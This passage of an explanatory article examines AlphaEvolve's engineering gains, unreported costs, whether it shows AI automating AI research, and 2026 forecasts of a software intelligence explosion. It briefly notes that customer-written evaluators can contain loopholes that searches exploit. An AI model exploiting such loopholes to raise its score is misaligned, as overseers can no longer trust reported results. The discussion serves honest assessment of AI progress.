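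The other result is a reduction of "nearly 9%" in the storage that software takes up. This matches a result in *Magellan* (Chen, Novikov and colleagues, 2026), which used AlphaEvolve to write a rule for when a compiler should replace a function call with a copy of the function. Across more than ten of Google's programs, the new rule made the files 8.79% smaller on average than the compiler's standard rule did. Google's existing neural network for this job had already achieved 8.52%, so the further gain was about a quarter of a percentage point. The stronger argument for the new rule is that it is 143 lines of ordinary code, which is easier to maintain than a neural network inside a compiler.

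### Release to customers

Google made AlphaEvolve available to all its cloud customers on 9 July 2026, as Beyer (2026) announced in *We're rolling out AlphaEvolve widely to solve Google Cloud customers' hardest problems*. Customers run the evaluator on their own computers, and Google's service sends them new candidates to test.

Some customers report much larger gains than Google's own. *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026) lists more than a dozen examples. The payments company Klarna doubled the training speed of one of its largest models, and FM Logistic shortened its warehouse routes by 10.4%. Klarna's gain is probably larger than the 1% for Gemini because it covers a whole training process, while Google's comes from a single kernel that experts had already tuned. Google also chose these success stories for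 an announcement, and it does not say how many customers tried the system and gained nothing.

Customers also have to write that evaluator themselves, and InfoQ (2026) points out that making one without loopholes takes real work.

### What the gains cost

Google has not published how much computing or staff time went into any of the four original results, or how many attempts failed. Novikov and colleagues gave a success rate for the mathematical problems, but for the engineering work they describe four successes and do not say how many other problems they tried.

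Later work suggests what may be missing. When AlphaEvolve wrote complete compiler rules for Chen and colleagues, over 65% of the candidates were invalid, though a separate tool for tuning the numbers cut this to 13%. When they tried to make programs faster instead of smaller, starting from scratch, one Gemini model stalled at 2.4% slower than the standard rule, and a newer one failed to beat that rule after about a week. Among the customers, Klarna's search went through nearly 6,000 candidates in three weeks, while the retailer Coolblue needed about 200 rounds to improve its sales forecasts by 5%.

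The amount of computing used to find the scheduling rule is unreported, but it probably matters little. Suppose the search tested 5,000 candidates at 100 machine-hours each, which would be a lot by the white paper's standards. In a hypothetical fleet of a million machines, recovering 0.7% of capacity would make up for those 500,000 hours in three days.

The missing figures for staff time are the more important gap. The white paper names five people who co-led the scheduling project and three others who contributed significantly, but does not say how long they worked on it. For the Gemini kernel, it compares months of work with days of automated experiments, but leaves out the time people spent preparing those experiments. Without these figures, nobody outside Google can work out how much engineering labour AlphaEvolve replaced.

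## Was it early evidence of AI automating AI research?

AlphaEvolve was early evidence that AI could automate one kind of AI research work, rewriting code to raise a score that people have defined. It did this on code that trains Gemini and beat a rule written by Google's experts. People still chose the problem and designed the test, so AlphaEvolve is much weaker evidence that AI could take over all of AI research. Broader evidence came in 2026, mostly from general coding agents.

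### What the developers claimed

In the white paper, Novikov and colleagues wrote that Gemini, through AlphaEvolve, "optimizes its own training process". This is accurate, but the Gemini models that proposed the edits did not change while AlphaEvolve ran. The 1% saving from the faster kernel makes Gemini cheaper to train, but it makes the model more capable only if Google spends the saving on more training or experiments.

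The white paper calls such gains "moderate" and puts the time needed to feed them into the next version of AlphaEvolve at months.

It also proposes a second loop, which could be more powerful, based on distillation. In distillation, developers train a model on the results of a slower or stronger system so that it learns to produce similar results directly. Over thousands of attempts, AlphaEvolve can find programs that Gemini would not write in one. If the next Gemini learned from those programs, it would start closer to that level, and a new AlphaEvolve built on it would probably get further. This loop would improve the model's abilities as well as lower its cost.

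Novikov and colleagues called distillation a natural next step in May 2025, but their May 2026 report does not mention it. The report lists "neural network building blocks" and "synthetic data generation" among the areas that AlphaEvolve has advanced, without giving details. Better network designs or training data could affect what a model can do, which a faster kernel does not, so these advances may matter more than the 1%, though nobody outside Google can tell.

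### How others described it

Many commentators went further than the developers. The Next Web (2025) called AlphaEvolve "a self-evolving AI" on the day of the announcement. Two days later, Romero (2025), in *How Google Created an AI That Improves Itself*, called it "the dawn of recursive AI" and said the biggest deal about it was self-improvement, along with the evolutionary method. The AI Explained podcast episode *AI Improves at Self-improving* described AlphaEvolve as perhaps "the most impressive yet" of the self-improving systems, though not the first.

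Some of these claims overstated the results. Romero credited the 1% saving to a better matrix multiplication algorithm, but it came from better tile sizes. Romero also wrote that there was "no human in the loop", which is true of the cycle of edits and scores but not of the project as a whole. AI Explained said that AI was now improving architectures and data, but the white paper reports no new architecture or training data for Gemini.

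Romero noticed that the gains were small and thought they were not yet good enough to matter for a high-level analysis. The excitement was about the fact that a loop existed and where it might lead. Google had also been using AlphaEvolve for about a year by then, so any speed-up was already part of the progress outsiders could see. The announcement was therefore no reason to expect a sudden jump.

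Davis found the savings at Google impressive but objected to much of the publicity. Davis thought AlphaEvolve was no more an agent than a desk calculator, and called the range of problems it can address "remarkably narrow". Scientific American's *New Google AI Chatbot Tackles Complex Math and Science* instead describes it as general-purpose, unlike systems such as the protein-structure predictor AlphaFold, whose learning algorithms people designed for a single task. Both descriptions are fair, because AlphaEvolve works in many subjects but only on problems where a program can score the answer.

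Davis saw no evidence that AlphaEvolve would be useful in science outside mathematics and little reason to expect it, a judgement that now looks wrong. According to the May 2026 report, AlphaEvolve has since improved a model that corrects DNA sequencing errors, which cut errors in detecting genetic variants by 30%, and has suggested quantum circuits with a tenth of the error of earlier ones. These are still problems where a computer can score the solutions, so the point about narrowness still holds.

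### Does improving one component count as research?

The case for treating AlphaEvolve as early evidence is that AI companies pay specialists to tune kernels, and faster code lets researchers run more experiments. If an AI system does work that would have taken those specialists months, it has automated some of the labour of AI research, even if the work looks uninspired.

Critics usually object that people did the parts of the work that make it research. Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?* points out that current systems rely on humans to set goals, design experiments and decide which changes count as progress. That was also true of AlphaEvolve. Davis adds that users can adjust many settings, and that nobody outside Google knows how much experience and trial and error it took to find good ones.

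On this view, AlphaEvolve belongs with earlier tools that helped to build AI without changing who was in charge. AI researcher Nathan Lambert gives the example of AutoML, which searched automatically for better network designs and settings, in *Lossy self-improvement*, a March 2026 essay in Interconnects. He says AutoML attracted great excitement between 2017 and 2022 but never changed his job.

Comparing AlphaEvolve to AutoML somewhat understates what it can do. An AutoML system usually searches among options that people have listed, while AlphaEvolve can write any code within the marked blocks, and the same system worked on a scheduler, a kernel and a circuit. Human engineers also often work towards goals that somebody else has set, and an engineer whose manager asks for a faster kernel is still doing AI research and development.

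AlphaEvolve therefore automated a research task but not a researcher's job, and the difference has a large effect on speed. If AI takes over a share p of the work and does it s times as fast, the whole job goes faster by a factor of

1 / (1 − p + p/s).

This is Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design. If kernel tuning were 5% of the work and AlphaEvolve made it instantaneous, the work as a whole would go only about 5% faster. Automating 50% would double the speed, and automating 95% would multiply it by 20. Most of the possible acceleration comes from automating the last few tasks, so success at the first few is weak evidence of how much acceleration will follow.

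### How much of AI research can a program score?

Kernels suit AlphaEvolve unusually well because the evaluator only has to time them. Some other parts of AI research also have a score, such as training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text.

Lambert doubts that such scores cover what matters most. In *State of play of AI progress*, published on Interconnects in April 2025, a month before the AlphaEvolve announcement, he argued that measures like the loss were not limiting AI progress. A model can score better on them without being more useful to people. Researchers also depend on intuition and luck. When Lambert and colleagues built a model called Tülu 3, a small set of artificial examples meant to teach it to follow instructions also improved its mathematics and reasoning. A search that scored only instruction-following would not have measured those other gains.

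In the 2026 essay, Lambert extends the argument to newer agents but does not discuss AlphaEvolve. Lambert writes that agents can already lower a model's loss by running experiments themselves, but that the best researchers make many ideas work together and balance many measures at once. Lambert estimates that over 90% of the difficulty in the later stages of training lies in getting the last 1% to 3% of performance without damaging the model's other abilities.

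Novikov and colleagues expect the range of scorable problems to grow, because results like AlphaEvolve's will give people more reason to write good evaluators. An evaluator can also train and test a small model, so AlphaEvolve could in principle search for better training methods. But a full Gemini training run is far too expensive to repeat for thousands of candidates. The search would have to rely on small experiments, whose results may not hold for large models.

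Shen, Burkhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Who evaluates the evaluator*, report that self-improving systems tend to improve for a while and then level off at a point that depends on how good the system is and how well its users measure improvement. For example, an agent that rewrites its own code and keeps the versions that pass more tests learns nothing more from those tests once it passes them all. *The Red Queen hypothesis* (University of Cambridge, 2026) announces a method for getting past this limit, developed by researchers at Cambridge, NVIDIA and Flower Labs. If the method works broadly, the fixed evaluator will be less of an obstacle than it was for AlphaEvolve.

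Another way around the problem would be to have a language model judge the research. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tested this on 92 pairs of AI safety proposals. The best model picked the proposal that experts preferred in 60% of pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for humans and 50% for guessing. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November, newer models scored near chance, one of them below it. With so few pairs, each score has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, and safety proposals may be harder to judge than other research. Still, the results give no reason to think that a model's opinion can yet replace a measured score.

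This matters for claims about recursive self-improvement. If language models can make discoveries only where a program can check the answer, training them faster produces more models with the same limitation. Something else would have to judge the answers that a program can't check. The mathematical breakthroughs of 2026 show that models can do much more than tune code, but computers can also check proofs.

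### What AI companies measured in 2026

By 2026, talk of self-improvement had mostly moved from AlphaEvolve to general coding agents, which take instructions in ordinary language and do not need a new evaluator for each task. *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, traces the sudden popularity of the phrase "recursive self-improvement" to an Anthropic report on its programmers. Anthropic's model Claude was writing 80% of the company's code, up from less than 5% before the preview release of its coding agent, Claude Code.

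The share of code is a crude measure, because writing code is only part of research and more code is not always better. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, looks at whole tasks. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these estimates of how often agents finished research tasks without human help:

| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
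|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

This is much broader evidence than one kernel, and the improvement in seven months is large. But people chose which tasks to give the agents. If researchers learned over those months which tasks agents do well, the success rate would rise even if the agents stayed the same.

Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve finished models. AlphaEvolve's 32% faster attention kernel belongs to the second category. The tasks are not directly comparable, but an evaluator and many attempts may still help with work that a general agent usually fails to finish alone.

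*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI itself says humans are "still central to AI development". The agents are also expensive, with some researchers using up to $23,000 worth a day.

In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Claude worked under human supervision, and the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. If that 26% had taken no time and the rest had gone no faster, Amdahl's law would give an overall speed-up of about 1.35 times. The true effect could be smaller, because supervision takes time, or larger, because agents also help with work that people lead.

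### Would the gains compound?

Lambert lists three conditions for recursive self-improvement: the loop must be closed, so that models keep producing better models; each round must bring bigger improvements than the last; and the process must not lose efficiency.

AlphaEvolve's loop doesn't clearly meet any of them. People are still involved between rounds, and each round has only a tiny effect on the next. If making Gemini's training 1% cheaper also let AlphaEvolve find savings 1% larger the next time, the second round would save 1.01% instead of 1%. Further improvements to the kernel that AlphaEvolve sped up could also save only about another 4% of training time.

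A much larger loop might behave differently. The research organisation Forethought makes this case in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*. A software intelligence explosion is a runaway speed-up of AI progress through better software, on a fixed stock of chips. The argument starts from AI systems that can do all of AI research, which AlphaEvolve cannot. A company with such systems could run far more automated researchers than there are leading human ones. These automated researchers would make AI software more efficient, so the same chips could run even more of them. But progress could slow because the easiest improvements come first and later ones take more work.

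The outcome depends on which effect is stronger. Let r be the number of times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. Each doubling of efficiency doubles the number of automated researchers, but the next doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much effort, so it takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before.

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings if the first takes six months |
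|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 times | about 20 months |
| 1 | the same | 5 years |
| 0.5 | 2 times | more than 500 years |

Progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. To estimate r, Forethought compared how fast software improved with how fast the number of human researchers grew. Software probably improved faster, which implies an r above 1. Forethought concludes that fully automated research could produce dramatically more advanced AI within months.

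However, the number of researchers is a rough measure of effort. Ideas spread from one branch of AI to another, so people outside the count also contributed. The estimate also comes from a period when the workforce grew fairly steadily, whereas an intelligence explosion would quickly multiply the workforce many times over. A modest error in the estimate could put r on the other side of 1.

Computing power is a more basic problem. Researchers need chips to run experiments, and by assumption the number of chips is fixed. Suppose that doubling both researchers and experiments doubles research output, but doubling researchers alone raises it by only 26% (a factor of 2^(1/3)). Then progress accelerates only if r is above 3. At r = 2, each doubling would take 12% longer than the last, instead of 29% less time.

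Forethought accepts that limited computing and months-long training runs would slow progress, but thinks both have plausible workarounds. Better algorithms have made experiments and training more efficient in the past, so the same chips could run more experiments as the software improves. AlphaEvolve's kernel is a small example of this. If every gain in efficiency increased the number of useful experiments by the same proportion, the threshold for r would fall back to 1. The threshold would stay above 1 if researchers had to test their ideas on ever larger models.

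Lambert expects other losses too. One researcher can make good use of three or four agents, and some can manage 30 or 40, but few people could think up 300 tasks a day. Copies of the same model also tend to produce similar ideas. And people will still decide which projects get billions of dollars' worth of computing. Lambert therefore expects progress to look more like a straight line than an exponential curve, even with AI models at the centre of the work.

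A reader who thinks a software intelligence explosion is likely answered some of these points in a comment on Lambert's 2025 essay. The essay criticised *AI 2027*, a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, partly on the grounds that making code faster does not solve the messy parts of research. The reader replied that this is already accounted for in the forecast, in which AI that fully automates coding speeds up research only about fivefold. The reader's own guess was threefold. In the forecast, a 25-fold speedup requires AI that beats people at every part of the job, including working with messy data and finding new approaches. Human researchers would need about five years to get from the first kind of AI to the second without AI's help. Lambert and this reader could agree about everything AlphaEvolve did and still disagree about an intelligence explosion, because they differ over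 how hard it is to automate the rest of a researcher's job.
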